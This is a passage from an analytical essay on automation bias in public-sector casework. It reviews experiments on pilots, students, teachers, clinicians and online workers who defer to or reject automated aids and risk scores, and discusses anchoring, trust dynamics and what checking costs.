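Most of these participants were students with a few hours of practice, but *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Aviation Today describes one event in which the aircraft's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

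The pilots evidently knew the rule but did not apply it. Surveys in which officials say a risk score is only one factor among many deserve some caution, because the pilots would have given an equally sensible answer about their alert.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. The Berlin students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake. If this happens in offices, an official who writes down her reasons for following a recommendation may honestly cite evidence she did not have.

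Unlike the false alert, an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) allows a comparison with pilots working without automation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice to shut down the wrong engine, and 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. On these figures, a quarter of the pilots would have made the error anyway, and the automated checklist would account for about 50 percentage points more.

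The 1998 study also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were, however, more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a report on paired experiments, found the same association among both students and commercial pilots. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful people may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. The failure of the experimental manipulation gives some support to the second explanation. An agency that writes "the official remains responsible" into its procedures cannot assume that this will make its officials check more.

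### From simulators to offices

Agencies cannot easily plant errors in real families' files, as researchers can in a simulator. In experiments, people followed an aid's mistakes even after being warned that it was imperfect, and some opened the right information but still missed that it contradicted the aid. Pilots also made such errors, so inexperience is unlikely to explain all of them.

The error rates do not carry over to public offices. Skitka's students had seconds to respond while they steered with a joystick, and the aid failed in about one event in eight. A caseworker may have 20 minutes for a file and see a wrong flag once a month. The extra time should help her, but long periods without a visible error might make her less attentive. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had to produce within a few hours effects that normally develop over months or years. A caseworker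 may also work for years without finding out which flags were wrong, whereas half of the students in their second experiment saw the aid fail at the start.

Officials also have no equivalent of gauges that are always right. An employer's letter can be forged, and a caller to a child-welfare hotline can be mistaken or malicious. Officials may therefore have reason to set contrary evidence aside more often than the students did, and more of those decisions will be reasonable. Contrary evidence is also harder for officials to find. The Berlin students could test most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, and a day of training had taught them which ones. A caseworker with a thick file may not know that it contains a relevant letter.

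## Why automated outputs are rated above neutral

Officials usually form an opinion of new software before they have used it. In experiments, people who rate an automated aid they have not yet tried tend to rate it above neutral, for example above 4 on average on a scale from 1 (completely unreliable) to 7 (completely reliable). Whether such a rating is too high depends on the aid's accuracy. A 6 is fair if the aid is nearly always right, but too high if it is barely better than chance.

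In 1954 Bruner and Tagiuri described a "leniency bias", a tendency to judge other people favourably. In their review *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), Madhavan and Wiegmann report that people tend to apply the norms of human relationships to "intelligent" machines, though they perceive and react to automated aids slightly differently from human teammates. Some of the favourable first rating may therefore be the benefit of the doubt that people give any new colleague.

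The questionnaires may also inflate the ratings. *Positive bias in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey* (2019) found that a widely used trust questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. An average slightly above its midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people think well of the aid.

Asking people to predict errors avoids this problem, because 20 errors in 200 means the same to everyone. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students were told that an aid was not perfect and predicted how many errors it would make in 200 trials. Students who expected help from a computer program predicted 14 errors on average (93 per cent right), while those who expected help from the previous participant predicted 46 (77 per cent right). Guessing would produce about 100 errors,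 so the students thought well of both helpers but much better of the machine. General leniency cannot explain that difference. However, the same report cites research from 1973 in which people expected little of automation at first.

### The camouflaged soldier

The students in these experiments looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. The researchers said that a program called the "contrast detector" scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

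In one experiment, the students saw the detector's verdict before they answered, and it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students over-relied on the detector more than they neglected it. The comparison has the same weakness as the mammography figures discussed earlier, because it combines the help from right verdicts with the harm from wrong ones.

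In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the detector's verdict. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

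The report attributes the contrast to timing, since a verdict can replace the student's own search only if it arrives first. But the students also made different decisions. In the first experiment they used a verdict to help with one photograph, while in the others they bet on a whole record. Some had reasons for the bet that had little to do with accuracy. In one experiment, 23 per cent wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves, but others felt they ought to be paid for their own work. Nine of 54 students with an automated aid gave that moral reason, as did 24 of 55 with a human helper. A student who thinks this way may believe the detector is better and still refuse to bet on it.

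In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies of how students' trust in an automated aid changed as they gained experience of the task. The students first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

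Students who learn that a program which looks for contrasts can mistake a shadow for a person can check the shadows, which helps them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They may also decide that the mistakes are understandable and stop worrying about them, which doesn't help. The increase in unwarranted trust suggests that the students responded at least partly in this second way.

### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

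In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but in practice they were more likely to neglect the automated ones. The researchers attribute this to a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever fail.

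This expectation can cause over-reliance early on and rejection later. A caseworker who believes that fraud flags are almost never wrong has little reason to open the file, so at first she follows the wrong flags along with the right ones. When she notices a mistake, it surprises her more than a colleague's mistake would. Suppose an aid makes 30 errors in 200 trials. That is twice as many as the students predicted for a machine but only two-thirds as many as they predicted for a person, so they would be disappointed if the aid were a machine and impressed if it were a person.

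Disappointment alone does not explain rejection, though. A machine that makes 30 errors is still better than a person who makes 46, and someone who only corrected her expectations of the machine would still prefer it. To reject it, she must also think that a machine that sometimes fails is no good at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from the all-or-none belief that it works either perfectly or not at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far people's trust fell after an error. High expectations therefore explain early over-reliance better than later rejection.

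Trust also falls more easily than it rises. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it. The drop was larger when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and marginally larger when their first answer had been right. Errors on cases that people find easy may therefore damage trust the most, even if the aid is better than they are on hard cases.

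This may be why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes. The students in Skitka's study also underestimated their aid, but they had a chance to see its errors. A caseworker who never sees an error could keep her high initial expectations, and may also grow careless.

More recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that people expect more of machines than of other people. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested this in loan decisions, X-ray evaluation and process control. In all three settings, participants trusted human support more than either AI or a conventional decision support system. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), participants in a simulated X-ray task were told that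 their advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. They trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least.

That ranking conflicts less with the soldier experiments than it seems to, because the human helper there was the previous participant, a student with no more training than the person being helped. Those students may have expected more of a computer than of a novice without thinking especially highly of computers. An official is more likely to compare new software with an experienced colleague, and these results suggest the software would start at a disadvantage. It is harder to reconcile the older work with the finding that trust fell and recovered in much the same way for all three advisers after errors, because the perfect-automation idea implies that people forgive machines less.

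### Why good ratings do not guarantee use

In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about an aid shape her trust in it, her trust shapes her intention to use it, and she then uses it if circumstances allow. An official who trusts the software may still not use it, because she has no time to consult it or finds that it takes more effort than it saves.

An official who rates an automated aid well above neutral may still ignore it if she trusts herself more. According to *A Framework of Automation Use*, people compare an aid's reliability with their own and rely on whichever seems better. Someone who rates an aid 6 out of 7 may therefore ignore it if she would give herself a 7. People tend to overestimate their own ability, which makes this more likely.

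In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants largely ignored both. Among those who did use the advice, people who liked the automation more than the person shifted towards it during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed.

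Even people's behavior can give mixed evidence of how much they trust an algorithm. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but found no difference in how often they agreed with it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. An official might likewise give a risk score too little weight and still read the file less carefully because of the score.

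### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants could earn money from forecasts and chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that people who had seen the algorithm err were less likely to choose it, even over a worse human forecaster. In one of the two topics tested, the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

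Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. According to the summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people were more likely to follow identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Participants typically estimated a number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw the advice and could revise their estimate.

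The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Dietvorst and his co-authors found aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while the people who showed appreciation had not seen it fail. The forecasters in Dietvorst's study also had to accept or reject the algorithm as a whole, whereas someone revising an estimate can move part of the way towards the algorithm's answer. A call screener might raise her own rating towards a new risk score in her first week, then refuse to let the score decide anything after seeing it fail a few times.

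Later research has not settled whether people are generally averse to algorithms or appreciate them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) still describes findings that range from aversion after errors to appreciation in other settings. Part of the disagreement is over how to define aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* points out that some researchers speak of aversion only when the algorithm is recognizably the better option, while others include any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. A caseworker who ignores untested software is averse only by the broader definition. The meaning used here is closer to the narrower one.

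People also rely more on algorithms than on other people's opinions as a task becomes harder, according to *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*. A 2020 review by Burton and colleagues, which *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarizes, traced algorithm aversion to five causes: false expectations, too little control, too little incentive to use the advice, a poor fit with how people think, and different ideas of what a rational decision is.

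Papers disagree about how expertise affects aversion to algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, but *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that expertise can weaken or reverse it. Consistent with the first, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' average performance, in part because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

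### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

Teachers in Greece also had professional expertise, but they deferred more to a wrong mark when it was labelled as an AI's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five answers were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

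| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points further from the fair mark, after adjustment for their background and region. The study's headline figure of 22 per cent comes from this adjusted estimate. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a separate test comparing the harsh and lenient versions found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

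The teachers had enough information, since the list nearly gave them the right answer. Most of their error was not due to the AI label. Teachers who thought the overly harsh mark came from a colleague were still 1.38 points off on average, more than four times the label's adjusted effect. The task was a single exercise with no consequences for a real student. Experiments with civil servants more closely resemble decisions in a public office.

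The teachers left more of the harsh error in place when it came from the AI grader than when it came from the human one, even though they rated the AI grader less favourably. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average rating was 0.03 for whether AI can grade fairly and −1.03 for their willingness to let it grade. These ratings are at or below neutral, unlike the first ratings in the soldier experiments. However, the teachers gave them after seeing a wrong mark.

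Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the label's effect in the harsh version to a belief that the AI was more able. This is hard to accept because teachers in their study rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The gap was smaller in the harsh version, perhaps because teachers took severity as a sign of competence. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

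## How reliability, workload and difficulty of checking change the error rate

The Greek teachers each marked a single exercise, so they had no time to get used to the AI. An official who uses the same software every day may check its output less and less as months pass without a visible mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model of complacency and automation bias includes this gradual change.

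### A run of successes

The model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* begins with how prone a person is to let her attention to the software slip. This depends on personal factors, such as her attitude to technology and confidence in her own ability. It also depends on her workload, the software's reliability and how much of the decision it takes over. These influences interact, so a sceptical caseworker with 40 open files may check fewer recommendations than a trusting one with little else to do.

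A caseworker whose attention slips leaves the file behind the software's output unopened, or barely reads it. This usually has no consequences, because the software is usually right. She finishes early, nobody complains, and she becomes a little more willing to skip the check next time. Some months later, the software flags a woman whose employer's letter would clear her. The caseworker no longer reads such letters, so she stops the woman's payments. If she had noticed the mistake, she would have checked more afterwards.

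The model explains how someone can become careless without deciding to. But it doesn't specify how large each influence is, so an agency can't use it to predict an error rate, and few experimental results could contradict it.

### When mistakes become rare

In simulator studies covered by Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people missed more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. High reliability also makes checking less rewarding. Suppose a caseworker handles 2,000 claims a year, spends ten minutes checking each recommendation, finds 60 per cent of the software's mistakes and never overrides a correct recommendation. The checking takes about 333 hours a year however reliable the software is, but the caseworker finds fewer mistakes in that time as the software improves.

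| Software is wrong in | Mistakes a year | Mistakes she finds | Checking time per mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim in 10 | 200 | 120 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 claim in 50 | 40 | 24 | 13.9 hours |
| 1 claim in 200 | 10 | 6 | 55.6 hours |

With the most accurate software, she spends 333 hours a year finding six mistakes. She also gets little practice at spotting mistakes, since there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 claims in a row contain none (0.995^100). If she stopped checking, only six of her 2,000 decisions would change, and she might never find out which ones.

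Whether the official would be wrong to stop checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An office might reasonably decline to spend 56 hours of work to prevent one small overpayment, but not if the mistake would leave a family without its income.

More accurate software can make an official worse at spotting its mistakes and still reduce the number that get through. Suppose the most accurate software makes her so inattentive that she finds only 20 per cent of its mistakes. Eight mistakes then get through each year, compared with 80 when the software is wrong in one claim in ten and she finds 60 per cent. She follows 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations instead of 40 per cent, but there are far fewer of them.

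### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found reports of automation bias in single tasks too, so a caseworker who reads one file at a time may also be prone to it. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. They also warned that few studies had reported whether the errors were significantly more frequent than in a control condition.

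The prescribing experiment, which both of them worked on, had such a control but gives the load explanation little support. Lyell and colleagues made some scenarios more complex by giving the students 17 pieces of information and eight medicines to prescribe, instead of six and three. In others, they interrupted the students with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the effect of the faulty software. After false alerts, errors of commission were 5 percentage points less common in the complex scenarios than in the simple ones, and 9.7 points less common in the interrupted scenarios.

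The length of the list may have made little difference to errors of commission because a false alert concerned one medicine, which the student could look up in the same way however long the list was. That doesn't explain the errors of omission. A longer list meant more medicines to look up, yet students missed the dangerous one about as often. However, they already missed it in nearly 78 per cent of the scenarios with faulty software, which left limited room for the rate to rise.

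The evidence on checking is clearer. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that prescribers checked less when they had the software's help, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the software was wrong.

### Time pressure

In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown ran during half of the estimates. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But under the countdown they moved further towards the AI's figure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means adopting the figure completely.

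Some of that extra reliance may have been sensible. Without the AI, participants' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 when they had to hurry, while the AI's accuracy stayed the same. If the AI's typical error was the same size as the participants' unhurried one, and its errors were independent of theirs, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.5 to 0.56 when they had to hurry. Participants increased the weight they gave it by almost the same amount.

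*Stuck on Suggestions* also concludes that time pressure made the bias more severe. When the AI misled them, participants ended up 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 widely scattered cases in each group, this difference is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper cites one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

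### Experience and confidence

In the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice. Accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones among inexperienced readers, 57 points lower among moderately experienced readers and 37 points lower among very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility. The AI was simulated, so these figures do not describe the products hospitals use now.

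The pathologists' reliance also fell by 0.06 with each step up the four bands of experience. The model therefore predicts a gap of 0.18 between pathologists with under five years' experience and those with over 15, but only two of the 28 participants were in the lowest band.

People may rely less on an aid as they gain experience in the job, but more as they get used to the aid itself. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* summarizes the 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found evidence that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. The review also found that familiarity with a technology can desensitize clinicians, so that they doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. A caseworker with 20 years in the job and five with the same software has both kinds of experience, and the evidence doesn't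 show which matters more.

Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets this as a sign that confidence may increase dependence. But participants rated their confidence as they submitted each answer, so someone who had just settled on a figure close to the AI's may have felt confident because the two agreed.

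### The effort of checking and correcting

Disagreeing with software often creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that work on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure was correct. The figures were supposedly extracted by an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong if they disagreed with it, while the others also had to enter the right one.

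Workers who had to enter the right figure accepted more suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree but did not make their decisions worse overall.

This result comes from a task with an unusually high error rate, since Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the seven suggestions were wrong. When most suggestions are right, avoiding needless changes matters more. If the extra work had the same effects in an office with accurate software, it would reduce the total number of errors by more than it did in the experiment. Requiring it would still be a bad rule if the additional wrong recommendations that officials accepted did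 serious harm.

Workers in the study who had a more negative attitude to AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The software's high error rate gave them an advantage, because a worker who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57 per cent and one who accepted every suggestion 43 per cent. If the software were wrong in one case in 200, the same suspicion could easily cause more errors than it prevented.

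How often people caught a wrong suggestion depended heavily on what they had to do to recognize it. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of mistakes that they had to apply the reporting rules to see. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it. Because nobody did the task without suggestions, it is unclear how many of the errors came from deferring to the suggestions and how many from the difficulty of the task.

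Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on later decisions. This seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment, in which students who saw the aid fail early were less likely to accept a later mistake. It also differs from a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, in which people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. But people can learn from an early mistake only if they notice it, and some of the online workers may have thought the three wrong figures were right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect either, but it was only 75 pence and could not help workers who didn't know the rules.

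### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Medical studies give the best idea of how often professionals make these errors in their own field. *Stuck on Suggestions* compares its own rate of 7 per cent with the 6 to 11 per cent that Goddard and colleagues found for clinicians who abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice. It also cites a pooled estimate that faulty decision aids make an incorrect clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would have made 20 wrong judgments in 100 would make about 25.

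*Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners as a result.

Advice from a language model can also mislead doctors trained to use AI. In a newsletter, Patel describes a 2025 randomized trial in which physicians with such training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The group given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent accuracy, while the group given suggestions without errors averaged 84.9 per cent. Patel attributes the difference to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI, so some of the gap may come from the error-free suggestions helping the second group.

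Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. So did three of the nine, but their evidence for the bias was much weaker. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Its counts are approximate, since its breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

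### Which findings apply to casework

Results that depend on a competing manual task or a ten-second countdown are a poor guide to how many wrong flags a caseworker would follow. *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, which is also true of a benefits office. A caseworker with a backlog can choose which files to read quickly, and she may well choose the types of case where the software has usually been right.

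The effects of rare mistakes and difficult checks are more likely to carry over to casework, because neither depends on a second task or a deadline of a few seconds. Checking may even be harder in casework than in the emissions task, where the table was on the same screen as the suggestion. To check a fraud flag, a caseworker may have to phone an employer and wait several days for an answer.

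## How officials move their own estimates towards a risk score

A call screener can't check a risk score the way a caseworker can check a fraud flag, by phoning the employer, because the score is a forecast. She can only compare it with her own impression of the family. The screener in the earlier example rated a family 8, then raised her rating to 14 after seeing a score of 16. If she then sends an investigator, the decision is still formally hers, but she might have closed the report if she hadn't seen the score.

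### Anchoring and sensible updating

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. In the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African. The average guess was 25 per cent among those who spun a 10 and 45 per cent among those who spun a 65, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

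According to the usual explanation, which Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) describe in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, people first ask whether the number could be right, then tend to adjust it too little. A screener who asks whether a family could be a 16 will look for facts that fit that score. The missed school days she passed over a minute ago now look like neglect, and she may give less thought to the grandmother who lives next door. If she finds nothing, she may decide she has overlooked something, because the program uses hundreds of pieces of data she had no time to read.

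She may well be right. Her second look might turn up an earlier removal she had missed, and then moving from 8 to 14 would be sensible. Unlike the wheel, a risk score carries information, and a person who ignored it completely would often do worse.

She can also count the same fact twice. Suppose she arrived at her estimate of 8 partly because of three earlier reports about the family, which the program also counted. If she moves up to 14 because of the score, and then to 15 because of the three reports, she has raised her estimate too much, even if the score is accurate.

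A person's final estimate alone cannot show whether they anchored on the risk score or updated sensibly. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by changing the score, changing when people see it, and comparing people's accuracy with and without it.

### How strongly scores pull

Most of the evidence comes from online experiments with lay people. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 American online workers how likely criminal defendants were to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Each worker read short profiles of 25 defendants and answered in steps of 10 percentage points. Some also saw a risk score from a program that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in American courts. On average, these workers' estimates were 61 per cent of the way from the unaided group's estimate to the program's score.

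The score pulled workers' estimates strongly towards it and made them more accurate. Green and Chen marked each answer from 0 to 1 by subtracting the squared error from 1. Workers who didn't see the score averaged 0.756, barely above the 0.75 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Workers who saw it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. Workers would have done even better by copying the score, so it is hard to call the average pull excessive.

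Of the 156 workers who described their method, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, as the anchoring explanation predicts. Another 58 judged the defendant first and then took the score into account. Both groups averaged 0.79.

However, when the score was higher than the unaided estimate, workers moved 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white ones. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. Double counting may explain part of this gap, because workers were also more willing to raise their estimates for defendants with more previous convictions, which the program had already taken into account. Fogliato and colleagues later looked for the same racial difference in their own experiment and did not find it.

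In 2019 Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments with COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use to predict reoffending. In the first, 225 online workers judged 40 defendants. Showing them the real COMPAS scores made no significant difference to their accuracy, which was 54.2 per cent without the scores and 51.0 per cent with them. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 per cent of the time.

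In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of a scale from 0 to 10. People who saw the lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.88, and those who saw the raised scores gave 5.96. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so the false scores shifted people's ratings by at least 35 per cent of the difference between the scores. Vaccaro and Waldo's own measure of this shift, averaged over the 40 defendants, is 57 per cent.

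They interpret this as anchoring, but the workers had good reason to move their estimates towards the scores. The workers believed that the scores came from a real program, and a short profile gave them little chance of finding out otherwise. Someone who trusts a thermometer that reads three degrees too high will also get the temperature wrong without having reasoned badly. The experiment still shows that a substantial part of an error in the score can carry over into the estimate of the person who is supposed to check it, and the effect on the defendant is much the same whether or not this counts as a bias.

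### Estimating first

If people move towards a score because they start from it, they should move less when they have already settled on their own estimate. Green and Chen tested this, along with several other ways of presenting a score, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, using 1,156 online workers for pretrial release and 732 for loans. In one condition, workers estimated the risk before seeing the score, then answered again after seeing it. The table gives average marks on the same scale from 0 to 1. The first row is calculated from how often the defendants and borrowers in the experiment failed.

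| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "30 per cent" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Workers without the score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Workers who saw the score with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Workers who estimated first: before the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Workers who estimated first: after the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Estimating first made people slightly more accurate, but there is little sign that it made them resist the score. Accuracy was generally higher in the conditions where workers matched the score more often, and it was highest when they estimated first. The first row also suggests that the workers' own estimates were not very informative, since someone who ignored the profiles and always answered 30 per cent would have done about as well as people who had both the profile and the score.

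The workers' first estimates were much better than those of people who never saw a score, although both groups had only the profile in front of them. Green and Chen think the workers had learned from the scores on earlier cases, so a first estimate may not be independent of the program. After a few hundred families, a screener who writes down her own number before she looks at the program's may have learned to rate families much as the program does. She would then agree with the score more often without moving her estimate towards it.

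Estimating first seemed to reduce the racial difference. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.38 greater for Black defendants than for white ones if workers saw it with the case, and 0.07 greater if they estimated first. These two figures are not quite comparable, because Green and Chen measured the first from other people's unaided estimates and the second from each worker's own. A simpler measure without this problem is the worker's estimate minus the score. This was 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones when workers saw the score with the case, and 0.6 points higher when they estimated first.

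Fogliato and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters if people see a program's estimate before or after making their own. They asked 531 online workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. After 14 practice cases, about half the workers saw the program's estimate next to each offender's description for the next 25 cases. The others gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the program's.

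Participants who saw the program's estimate from the start gave estimates that were 16.1 percentage points away from it on average. Those who gave their own estimate first began 18.8 points away and finished 13.3 points away after seeing the program's. Giving a first estimate therefore brought people's final estimates closer to the program's, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The paper concludes that participants did not anchor on the program's predictions, meaning that seeing a prediction early did not influence them more than seeing it later. The predictions still influenced both groups. Participants who answered first moved an average of 37 per cent of the way towards the program's estimate after seeing it. Those who saw the estimate from the start finished closer to it than the other group had been before seeing it.

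One possible reason is that people feel they ought to revise when they see a second screen on which the score is the only new item. Participants who gave an estimate before seeing the score reported revising 59 per cent of their estimates because of the program, compared with 36 per cent in the group that saw everything at once. Participants also worked fast, with a median of ten seconds per assessment, so some of those who saw everything at once may barely have looked at the score. The experiment does not support the idea that making a first estimate always protects people from being influenced by a score. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups, at 57.4 and 57.6 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for the program.

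Participants also had to predict, yes or no, whether each offender would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the program's score changed this answer in only 10.2 per cent of cases, and their agreement with the program rose from 61.7 to 65.4 per cent. A screener could likewise raise her private estimate from 8 to 14 and still close the report because the call was about something minor. A study that measures only estimates will therefore overstate the score's effect on decisions, and much of the effect on judgment will be missed if only decisions are measured.

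### When the score changes how much risk matters

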